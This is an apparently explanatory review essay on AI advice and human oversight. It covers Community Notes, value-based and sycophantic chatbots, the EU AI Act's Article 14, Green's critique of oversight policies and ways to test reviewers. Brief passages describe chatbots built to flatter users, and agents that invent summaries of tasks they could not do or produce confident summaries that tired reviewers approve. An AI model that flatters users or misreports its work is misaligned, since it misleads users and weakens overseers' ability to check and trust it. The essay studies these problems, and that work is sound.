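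If members of a community stop arguing over contested posts, that loss is harder to repair. A small forum could lose the way its members decide what they value, while a large platform whose contractors already apply fixed rules may have little such argument to lose.

When a model moderates posts using a policy written in its prompt, the policy writer's values decide the outcome where the wording is clear and does not conflict with the developer's instructions. Where the policy uses vague words such as "demeaning", the model relies on what it learned in training, including from other people's judgements. Users can contest a decision effectively only if they can see the prompt and appeal to a person with the authority to overturn the decision.

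### AI feedback for writers of Community Notes

Platforms can also leave a misleading post up and add information to it. Urman, Hannak and Makhortykh surveyed 398 American adults for *User Attitudes to Content Moderation in Web Search* (2023). Of the measures for handling misleading or offensive search results, respondents most supported informing users about them and least supported removing them. People who were more conservative or had less trust in search results were more likely to oppose moderation.

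Community Notes, which began on X, puts information under a post without removing the post. Volunteers write notes, and other volunteers rate them. A note appears only if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would replace its fact-checking programme in the United States with a similar system.

The need for agreement slows the system down. *AI Feedback Enhances Community-Based Content Moderation through Engagement with Counterarguments* (Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2025) cites research on the system's first four years, which found that only 13.55% of posts with a proposed note ever displayed one, after an average of 26 hours. Mohammadi and Yasseri tested whether AI feedback could help people write notes that both sides would find useful.

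In one study, 893 Democrats and Republicans wrote notes on political posts. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, then gave each writer feedback that was randomly assigned to argue against the note, support it or neutrally restate it. About half of the writers were told the feedback came from a human expert. All the writers then revised their notes, and 1,354 other Democrats and Republicans rated the original and revised versions for helpfulness from 0 to 10.

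The researchers measured how much writers used the feedback by how similar the revised note was to it in meaning. An increase of 0.1 in similarity went with about 43% higher odds of a better result among Democratic raters and 28% higher odds among Republican raters. Writers used opposing arguments less than supportive feedback. It made no significant difference whether they thought the feedback came from a person or an AI, or whether the post supported their own party.

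Mohammadi and Yasseri conclude that opposing arguments improved notes most when writers engaged with them, but the evidence for this is limited. Among Democratic raters, the link between engagement and improvement was almost the same for opposing and supportive feedback (3.71 and 3.66 on the scale of their statistical model). Among Republican raters, it was stronger for opposing feedback (3.82 versus 2.24), but these estimates are so uncertain that the difference could easily be due to chance.

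The researchers randomly assigned the kind of feedback, but writers chose how much of it to use. Those who used more may have been more careful and would have improved their notes anyway. A writer could also get a high similarity score by copying GPT-4's wording. In one example, a writer kept their position but borrowed phrases from the feedback, and the note's ratings rose. Raters may simply have preferred GPT-4's prose. Researchers could test whether the opposing arguments themselves helped by comparing the average improvement of everyone who received them with that of everyone who received supportive feedback, including writers who ignored their feedback.

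Helpfulness is also different from accuracy. Both parties might like a politely worded note that contains a mistake, and nobody in the experiment checked the facts. Paid participants may behave differently from the volunteers who write real notes, many of whom have strong political commitments.

In Community Notes, the values shared by raters with opposing views prevail. Any contributor can contest a note by rating it unhelpful or writing another. In the experiment, the writer kept control of the text. GPT-4 had no instruction to favour a party, but if its arguments leaned one way, the same slant could enter thousands of notes.

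Requiring agreement protects each side from notes that only the other side likes, but it also lets either side block an accurate note. Mohammadi and Yasseri cite a report by the Center for Countering Digital Hate on misinformation about the 2024 American presidential election, which found that 74% of accurate notes were never shown to users. When the two sides cannot agree, the post stays up without a note, as its author would have wanted.

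## Chatbot advice when the user's values conflict

The disputes over posts were between people who disagreed about what a platform should allow, but one person's values can also conflict, as when a parent must choose between a promotion and more time with the children. People now ask chatbots for advice on such choices, and no later event will show whether the advice was right. If the parent takes the promotion and regrets it, she still can't know how she would have felt about turning it down.

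Researchers can't measure appropriate reliance when a question has no right answer, because they can't tell whether people should have followed the advice. They can still measure how far advice shifts people's answers, and ask which adviser people prefer and what they would let it do for them.

### Sharing a decision and sharing reasons

An adviser can agree with a user about what to do but not why, or the reverse. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (Park, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested which kind of agreement people want from a chatbot.

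The researchers first gave 121 adults in the United States and Britain a questionnaire with 21 short descriptions of people. Participants rated how similar each person was to themselves, and their answers gave a score for each of ten basic values, such as benevolence (care for family and friends) and achievement (personal success). Each dilemma in the experiment set two of these values against each other. The researchers assumed that a participant's values favoured the option that served the value she scored higher on.

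The paper illustrates the design with a parent who puts family first and is deciding about a promotion. Three advisers, all built from her answers, would reply differently.

| What the adviser shares with her | Recommendation | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decision and reasons | Keep the family time | Being present for the children is how she cares for them |
| Decision only | Keep the family time | Saying no now leaves her free for a bigger offer later |
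| Reasons only | Take the promotion | The extra money is how she will care for them in the long run |

The experiment itself used eight other dilemmas, such as whether to go to a best friend's birthday party or prepare for a work presentation. The advisers were shown as blue, green and pink chatbots, and each followed its own rule throughout. After reading all three replies to a dilemma, participants chose the adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision of their own.

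Participants chose the adviser that shared only their reasons 40% of the time, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision 31% of the time, and the one that shared only their decision 29% of the time. They chose the first significantly more often than either of the others. Park and colleagues suggest that people may value an alternative to the option they would normally favour, provided the adviser argues for it from values they hold.

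A simpler explanation is that participants ignored the reasons and picked an adviser that recommended what they would do themselves. Two of the three advisers recommended the option that the questionnaire favoured, and one recommended the other option. If participants preferred the other option in 40% of cases, the only adviser recommending it would get 40% of the choices and the remaining two would get about 30% each, which is almost exactly what happened.

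Participants could easily have preferred that option, because a values questionnaire is only a rough guide to decisions. In one dilemma, a pianist's friend asks her to play at charity events for free but pays the other performers. About 88% of participants put concern for others above success and status, so for most of them the adviser that shared only their reasons was the one that told the pianist to charge a fee. Many kind people would agree with that advice. Participants also preferred this adviser more strongly in dilemmas of this sort.

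Comparing the two advisers that recommended the same option tests the effect of reasons more cleanly. The adviser that also shared the participant's reasons was not significantly more popular (31% against 29%). Participants may have found the reasons hard to tell apart. When other people checked the replies beforehand, they rated the difference between the reasons in pairs recommending the same option at an average of only 3.02 out of 5.

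Park and colleagues also wrote replies that shared neither the participant's decision nor her reasons, but did not show them to her. If participants had chosen an adviser giving such replies as often as the one that shared only their reasons, the shared reasons could not have explained their choice.

### Letting the adviser act

Participants then considered the same advisers for new tasks, without seeing what the advisers would say. For six of the tasks, including apologising to a friend, dividing $1,000 among charities and choosing between job candidates, participants said which adviser, if any, they would consult and which they would let act for them. They also read messages from five friends who wanted advice, and chose whether to write a reply themselves or let an adviser draft one for them to edit.

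In the new tasks, the adviser that shared only participants' reasons lost 12.9 percentage points relative to the adviser that shared both, and neither was significantly more popular. People may like an adviser that challenges them but want an agent to do what they would have done. We would also expect this change if participants had been choosing between options all along, since the new tasks did not show any recommendations.

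Participants refused every adviser in 12% of choices about consulting, 27% about drafting and 38% about acting. The comparison between consulting and acting is the most reliable because both used the same six tasks. Participants refused to let an adviser act almost as often in personal matters (37%) as in decisions about other people (40%). Participants with the strongest preferences between competing values were the most likely to write to their friends themselves, turning down a draft 41% of the time, compared with 16% for those with the weakest preferences.

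All of these uses were hypothetical, and no adviser sent a message or gave away any money. Participants never said what they would do in any of the eight dilemmas, before or after reading the advice. The study therefore measured which adviser people chose, not whether the advice changed their decisions.

### Chatbots that argue about public spending

*A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (Wise, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured whether people's views changed after they talked to a chatbot. The researchers asked 336 Americans to rate, from 1 to 8, whether the government should cut or raise defence spending. Each participant then exchanged at least six messages with a chatbot and gave a second rating. One chatbot argued for a cut, one for an increase and one stayed neutral.

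Average support for spending fell by 0.25 points after conversations with the neutral chatbot. It rose by 0.18 points with the chatbot that argued for an increase, a significant difference from the neutral result. It fell by 0.44 points with the chatbot that argued for a cut, which was not significantly different from the neutral result.

Wise and colleagues conclude that chatbots persuaded people when they matched their values and could backfire when they did not, but the study's own counts only partly support this. They defined a match by political side, so a chatbot arguing for cuts matched liberals and one arguing for increases matched conservatives.

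| Participants and chatbot | Moved towards the chatbot | No change | Moved away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 46 liberals, for a cut (match) | 35% | 54% | 11% |
| 33 conservatives, for an increase (match) | 48% | 39% | 12% |
| 62 liberals, for an increase (mismatch) | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| 35 conservatives, for a cut (mismatch) | 23% | 43% | 34% |

Liberals moved towards the mismatched chatbot about as often as towards the matched one. Only 13% of liberals raised their rating after talking to the neutral chatbot, so the chatbot that argued for an increase seems to have persuaded quite a few. Wise and colleagues count the 32 liberals who kept the same rating as cases of backfire, and some of them defended their position more firmly afterwards. But only seven liberals moved away from the chatbot's position.

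The conservatives' results look more like backfire, since 12 of the 35 who heard the argument for a cut raised their rating. However, 9 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the neutral chatbot also did, and a difference of three people is weak evidence. The study may have missed some backfire, because the researchers left out people who quit before sending six messages, and some of them could have quit because the chatbot annoyed them.

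The experiment also provides little evidence about how people respond when a chatbot's reasons match their own. The researchers instructed both persuasive chatbots to argue from fiscal conservatism, so a liberal might get a recommendation they liked, supported by conservative reasons.

An earlier experiment found that chatbots with an opposing political bias shifted people's decisions towards that bias. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Democrats and Republicans divide a city budget, discuss it with a version of GPT-3.5 and then revise it. After talking to a conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Republicans who talked to a liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points. Recognising that the chatbot was biased did not reduce its effect.

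### Moral answers with and without reasons

In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, a study from Moscow, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) varied whether a supposed AI gave reasons for its moral judgments. They gave 165 people 18 moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one life to save several. In 12 of them, participants first heard answers that went against common moral norms. Some joined a video call with six of the researchers' helpers, who posed as participants and all gave the same answer, four of them before the real participant's turn. Others heard a recorded robotic voice that they believed was an AI, which gave either just an answer or an answer with a sentence or two about an ethical principle. A control group heard no answers.

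The researchers measured conformity as the average distance from a reference answer, so a lower figure meant more conformity. The average distance was 1.56 for the AI without reasons, 1.23 for the AI with reasons and 1.12 for the human majority. Adding reasons increased conformity to the AI significantly. The AI with reasons did not differ significantly from the human majority, but each group had only about 40 people, so the two could still have had different effects.

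Participants also wrote their answers on a private form. In the group that faced a human majority, 56% of spoken answers differed from the written ones, compared with 2.6% in the group that heard the AI's reasons. Venerina and colleagues conclude that people went along with the majority in public, whereas the AI's reasons changed their minds. In an interview, one participant said the AI had made the decision clearer but that the decision was still their own.

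The private answers are weaker evidence of influence than they seem, because if people feel no pressure from a machine, what they say will match what they write whether or not it has influenced them. The evidence of influence therefore rests on the distance measure, which the paper describes confusingly. According to the paper, the reference answers came from the control group, which received no advice, so it is unclear why being close to them would show conformity. The AI's reasons also appealed to general principles and not to each participant's values, so the experiment can't show whether people are more persuaded by reasons based on their own values.

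### Flattering chatbots

If chatbots mostly tell people what they want to hear, their advice should push people further in the direction they already favour. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested this with 1,510 Americans on 30 tasks, including sharing money with a stranger, investing savings and estimating a tax bill. Most of the tasks had real money at stake.

Each participant did ten tasks and began each by saying which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to make them feel confident about their leaning, or went straight to their final choice. Without a chatbot, the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions differed by an average of 1.03 standard deviations, a unit based on how much people's choices vary.

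The ordinary chatbot reduced this gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, even though 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. With a more flattering version, 77% of the considerations supported the user's leaning, and the gap was about the same as with no chatbot. Flattery therefore affected choices, but only enough to cancel the moderating effect of the conversation. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to widen the gap.

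On average, talking to an ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning, even when the choice depended on their values. The effect did not differ significantly between moral and non-moral tasks, or between subjective tasks and those with a correct answer.

It is less clear whether that improved their decisions. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. In subjective tasks, Conlon and Schwardmann had to rely on people's confidence that they had chosen well. This confidence rose, which they interpret as a sign of better decisions. But the more flattering version raised confidence further and seemed to improve accuracy less. A generous person might give away less money after talking to a chatbot and feel surer of her choice, even if her first inclination fit her values better.

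### What each study counts as influence

| Study | Recorded before the advice | Recorded afterwards | Measure of influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Values | Preferred adviser and hypothetical uses | None |
| Wise and colleagues | Rating of defence spending | Second rating | Change, compared with a neutral chatbot |
| Fisher and colleagues | Budget and political opinions | Revised budget and opinions | Change, compared with a neutral chatbot |
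| Venerina and colleagues | No answers to the dilemmas | Spoken and written answers | Distance from a reference answer |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Direction of leaning | Final choice | Gap between opposite leanings, compared with no chatbot |

Even a balanced conversation with a chatbot can change someone's mind, so a neutral chatbot is not equivalent to no advice. Only Conlon and Schwardmann compared how much people changed from a recorded starting point with and without advice.

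An unchanged choice is especially hard to interpret because none of these measures can distinguish ignoring the advice from considering it carefully and finding it weak. A parent who still keeps her family time after hearing the case for the promotion may have done either.

### Good judgement or confirmation

Advice based on a person's own values can change her decision by giving her new information about the consequences. Suppose the parent gives her family three times as much weight as her career. She scores the promotion's effect on her family as −2 and its effect on her career as +4. The total is 3 × (−2) + 4 = −2, so she turns down the promotion. An adviser then points out that the extra money would pay for help at home, and she revises the effect on her family to −1. The total is now 3 × (−1) + 4 = +1, so she accepts the promotion.

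Her priorities haven't changed, but she better understands what the promotion would mean for them. An adviser that talked only about her career would have had to persuade her that the benefit was worth more than 6, or that her family mattered less than she thought. On this view, preferring an adviser that shares one's values is good judgement. Shared values matter even more when a chatbot acts for someone who can't check everything it does.

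The opposing view is that an appeal to someone's values can make almost any recommendation attractive. For every dilemma, Park and colleagues had a language model argue for both options from the same value. An adviser's talk about the children is therefore no evidence that the promotion would be good for them. The parent might accept the claim about help at home without checking it because the adviser seems to care about the right things. This would resemble selective adherence, except that the advice would fit her values instead of a stereotype.

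There is some evidence for this concern. Of the 95 participants in Park and colleagues' study who explained their overall choice of adviser, 31 said that it matched their own views, values or choices, which was the most common reason. Park and colleagues also cite research in which people examined an AI's reasoning less closely when they agreed with its conclusion.

However, people do not seem to want a chatbot to agree with them as much as possible. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more flattering chatbot slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. Someone who welcomes a different opinion may still be too quick to believe an argument that appeals to her values.

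To test whether shared values make people less careful with advice, researchers could record people's decisions and reasons, then give them advice based on either a true or a false claim about the consequences. Half would read an argument that appeals to a value they hold strongly, and half an argument that appeals to one they care less about. If people accepted false claims more often when the argument appealed to their own values, sharing those values would be making them less careful. Researchers could check whether a promotion would pay for a parent's help at home, for example, without deciding whether the parent should take it.

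## The European Union's duty of human oversight

Someone who asks a chatbot about a promotion can ignore its answer, and she is the one who lives with the result. A loan applicant has to rely on a bank employee to notice if the credit score on the employee's screen is wrong. The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, makes human oversight a legal duty for many systems of this kind, mainly through Article 14.

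### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 covers only "high-risk" systems, which fall into two groups. The first consists of products covered by certain EU safety laws, and safety components of those products. The second consists of systems for sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as education, credit scoring, public services, asylum and criminal proceedings. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, cite a European Commission estimate that 5-15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

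The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a legal analysis of the duty, overseers must be able to understand the system's strengths, weaknesses and output, and to guard against automation bias. They must also be able to reject an output or shut the system down. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

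Suppose a bank buys a credit-scoring system. The provider has to build a screen that lets a loan officer understand a score and reject it. The bank has to choose and train the officer, and give her the authority to reject scores.

Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on" the output. Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias. The Act mentions no other cognitive bias and has no matching clause on algorithm aversion. They suggest that lawmakers may have worried less about people wrongly overriding machines than about people handing their decisions to them. A provider could then display doubts about every score as a precaution, which would encourage officers to reject good advice and so harm the bank and its customers.

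### When the duty starts

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets their start date as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's summary, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

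Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. A bank could therefore buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and keep using it for years without Article 14 applying. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The amendment leaves the wording of Articles 14 and 26 unchanged but weakens a related duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. They must now take measures to support that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level of it. The Commission may also limit duties such as those in Article 14 for some products where other EU safety laws give equivalent protection.

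### Human review under other EU laws

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows such decisions if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person consents. Having an employee approve every result may not avoid the restriction. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether the lender's decision depended decisively on the agency's credit score, even if an employee had the power to decide otherwise. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

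Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to decide complaints about content moderation under the supervision of qualified staff, and not solely by automated means. The rule applies to the complaint, so software alone can still make the initial decision to remove a post.

### Why awareness is hard to enforce

Warnings gave unreliable protection against automation bias in the diagnostic experiments. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that a provider should not be able to satisfy Article 14 just by giving loan officers a notice that people tend to over-rely on AI. The article requires effective oversight, so in their view providers should have to take measures that actually reduce the bias. Courts have had no chance to confirm this reading because the duty does not apply yet.

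The provider controls some causes of automation bias, such as the interface and the instructions, and the deployer controls others, such as workload and training. But the clause on awareness of this bias mentions only the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier think Article 26 plausibly extends the duty to deployers, since an overseer's "necessary competence" should include knowing about the bias. Even so, if a tired bank officer accepts a wrong score on a confusing screen, the provider can blame the bank for her workload and the bank can blame the provider for the screen.

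It is also hard to prove that bias caused a particular mistake. Suppose 100 loan officers see an application with a wrong score, and 50 make the wrong decision. Another 100 see the same application without a score, and 20 get it wrong. If the wrong score never helped anyone, it caused about 30 of the 50 errors. Nobody can tell whether a particular officer was one of the 30 or one of the 20 who would have been wrong anyway, and a court may have only one officer's decision to examine.

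*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed torn knee ligaments from MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. The paper presents this as an example of the awareness clause failing. The figure suggests that such errors are common, but it would test the clause only if the clinicians had received the kind of help the clause requires.

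In some cases, people disagree about whether there was a mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier describe a hiring system whose provider considers a shortlist fair if the selection rate for each group is at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. A manager who accepts the list may be deferring to the system, or she may reasonably think that a difference of one person is little evidence of unfairness. EU discrimination law does not require her to follow the provider's 80% rule.

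For now, Laux and Ruschemeier think the most practical evidence would come from psychologists who review the conditions of oversight. The psychologists could examine what the overseers knew about automation bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

A provider can decide for itself that a system for a use listed in Annex III is not high-risk, and the duty of human oversight in Article 14 then does not apply. One ground is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. People may still over-rely on a tool that its maker intended only as support. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to check their safeguards against automation bias before claiming this exception.

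### Green's case against relying on oversight

Laux and Ruschemeier want a stronger duty of oversight. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, doubts that oversight should be the main safeguard at all. Green, who also co-led the mock bail and loan experiments, examined 41 policy documents from around the world, including the original proposal for the AI Act. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasise human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. His argument runs as follows:

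1. These policies let governments use risky algorithms if a person oversees them, which assumes that the person can catch the algorithms' mistakes.
2. People cannot do this reliably. They follow wrong advice and override good advice, and neither explanations nor training solves the problem.
3. The mistakes therefore continue, but officials and the public worry less about them because a person is involved. The policies legitimise tools that governments should have improved or rejected.
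4. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the person who used the tool, although they chose it and designed it.
5. Governments should therefore stop relying on human oversight as the remedy for harmful algorithms.

Green's example of the third step is *State v. Loomis*. In this 2016 case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts rearrest, as long as they used their own discretion in sentencing. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the tool. Green finds this reasoning circular. There is no reason to show judges a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court still has to ask whether the tool is good enough.

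Green's example of blame is the Detroit police's arrest of an innocent Black man after a false facial-recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the operators. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they decided to put such a system into use.

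The second step is the most open to dispute. Most of the mid-Atlantic judges did worse than their tool, as Green would expect, but Allegheny County's screeners made up for many of their own tool's wrong scores. Oversight seems to work in some places and fail in others, so a law should not assume either result. The fourth step does not depend on the second, because leaders can blame a reviewer for a rare lapse even if she usually catches mistakes. Green also points out that perfect oversight would not fix a tool whose purpose is unjust, such as one that expands surveillance.

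### Putting the burden of proof on the institution

Green proposes institutional oversight instead. An agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing before using it for important decisions, and show evidence that any human oversight it proposes would work. Without that evidence, the oversight would be assumed to be ineffective.

The agency would first ask whether the use is so harmful that the government should ban it. It would then consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could do most or all of the work. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide alone. In the other two cases, people would decide alone unless tests showed that the algorithm improved their decisions.

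Green suggests that developers run these tests with laypeople first and then with the professionals who would use the system. The agency would publish its report, and the public or an elected body would have to approve it. He cites a 2018 law in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

The results of such tests may not carry over to real work, as the contrast between Green's online experiments and the Dane County trial suggests. Green's plan also keeps human decision-making as the default, which would delay helpful tools as well as harmful ones. Whether the plan is worthwhile therefore depends partly on how well people already decide without the tool.

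### Conditions for effective oversight

Other researchers think oversight can work under certain conditions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, take three from earlier work by Sterz and colleagues. Overseers must be competent, want to do the job well, and work where good oversight brings rewards. A bank that pays loan officers by the number of applications they process would fail the third condition even if it trained them well.

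In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a commentary on American policy, Spatola (2026) adds that officials must be able in practice to use their right to override. He also reports that systems that gave people direct answers, rather than helping them deliberate, were associated with growing reliance. People became worse at noticing even obvious errors when these systems later gave wrong answers. An institution that tests its overseers only in their first week could therefore miss this decline.

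Green could accept much of this, since he agrees that measures such as cognitive forcing may improve oversight. The main disagreement is over who must show that the conditions exist. Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not expressly require anyone to test, before a system goes into use, whether overseers catch its mistakes.

### What a testable duty could contain

An institution can measure automation bias over many decisions, though a court cannot establish it from one. Mitchell and colleagues, like Neely, suggest planting known errors in a system's output. If a reviewer misses too many, her employer could give her a break, different work or more training.

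The test should also include correct advice, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Suppose a bank adds invented applications to its officers' work, 200 with correct recommendations and 200 with wrong ones. The officers reject 120 of the wrong recommendations and 30 of the correct ones. They catch 60% of the errors, and 80% of their rejections are justified (120/150).

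These results look good only because half of the planted recommendations were wrong. If 50 of every 1,000 real recommendations are wrong and the officers behave in the same way, they will catch 30 errors but reject about 143 correct recommendations. Only about 17% of their overrides will be right, and they will make about 163 wrong decisions, compared with 50 if they always followed the system. A regulator should therefore ask how often officers catch wrong recommendations and how often they reject correct ones, and apply both rates to the system's real error rate.

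Planted errors are also better for judging an institution than for judging an individual. An officer who catches 12 of 20 scores 60%, but her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. To find out how many mistakes the advice causes, the bank would also need officers to decide some of the invented cases without the advice.

| Measure | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
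| Planted errors caught | Whether reviewers notice wrong advice | Reviewers may be more careful if they expect a test |
| Share of overrides that are right | Whether disagreement improves decisions | The right answer in real cases may be unknown |
| Time per case | Whether reviewers are rushing, especially on complex cases | Experienced reviewers may be faster without being careless |
| Reviewer's own answer before the advice | How often advice changes right answers to wrong ones, and the reverse | Reviewers may enter a careless first answer to save time |

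Mitchell and colleagues warn that these measures are a form of workplace surveillance that employers could use to judge staff performance. People may also change their behaviour to meet a target without improving their decisions. According to Green, some official guidance on the GDPR already treats very frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that no human really made the decision. Reviewers could avoid that suspicion by overriding good advice at random.

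EU regulators could encourage such tests without amending Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier want the Act's technical standards to refer to the latest research on how people use AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. They think compulsory testing of every oversight arrangement would be too expensive for lawmakers to accept, so they suggest a cheaper checklist of known causes and remedies. But a checklist would show only that the bank had trained its officers, not whether the training worked, which planted errors could test.

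### AI agents and the limits of review

These tests suit a reviewer who sees one recommendation per case. An AI agent carries out a task in many steps with little direction and may edit files, send messages or spend money. If an agent takes 400 actions and a person spends 30 seconds checking each one, the review takes three hours and 20 minutes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls approval of every action in a long task "impossible by construction". It argues that overseers need a record of what the agent did, not just of its predictions.

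Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents also make people worse at reviewing. Users get tired of approving one request after another and stop reading them. Experienced programmers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan. As people do less of the work themselves, they may lose the skills to spot mistakes. If developers train agents on users' approvals, they may reward confident summaries that tired users accept without checking.

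The problem of volume is clear, but the evidence that agents erode people's skills is still limited, and comes partly from users' own accounts and partly from studies of other kinds of automation. One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to evaluate, while an agent asks them to authorise actions during a plan already under way. People may still adapt, but they would need a way to find out which of their approvals were mistakes.

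A company could require approval only for actions with serious consequences, and group related steps so a person can review them together. It could also compare the agent's summaries with the full record of its actions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving agents tasks they cannot complete, such as summarising a deleted file, to see whether they report the failure. If an agent invents a summary instead, even a careful reviewer who sees only that summary may be unable to catch the error.
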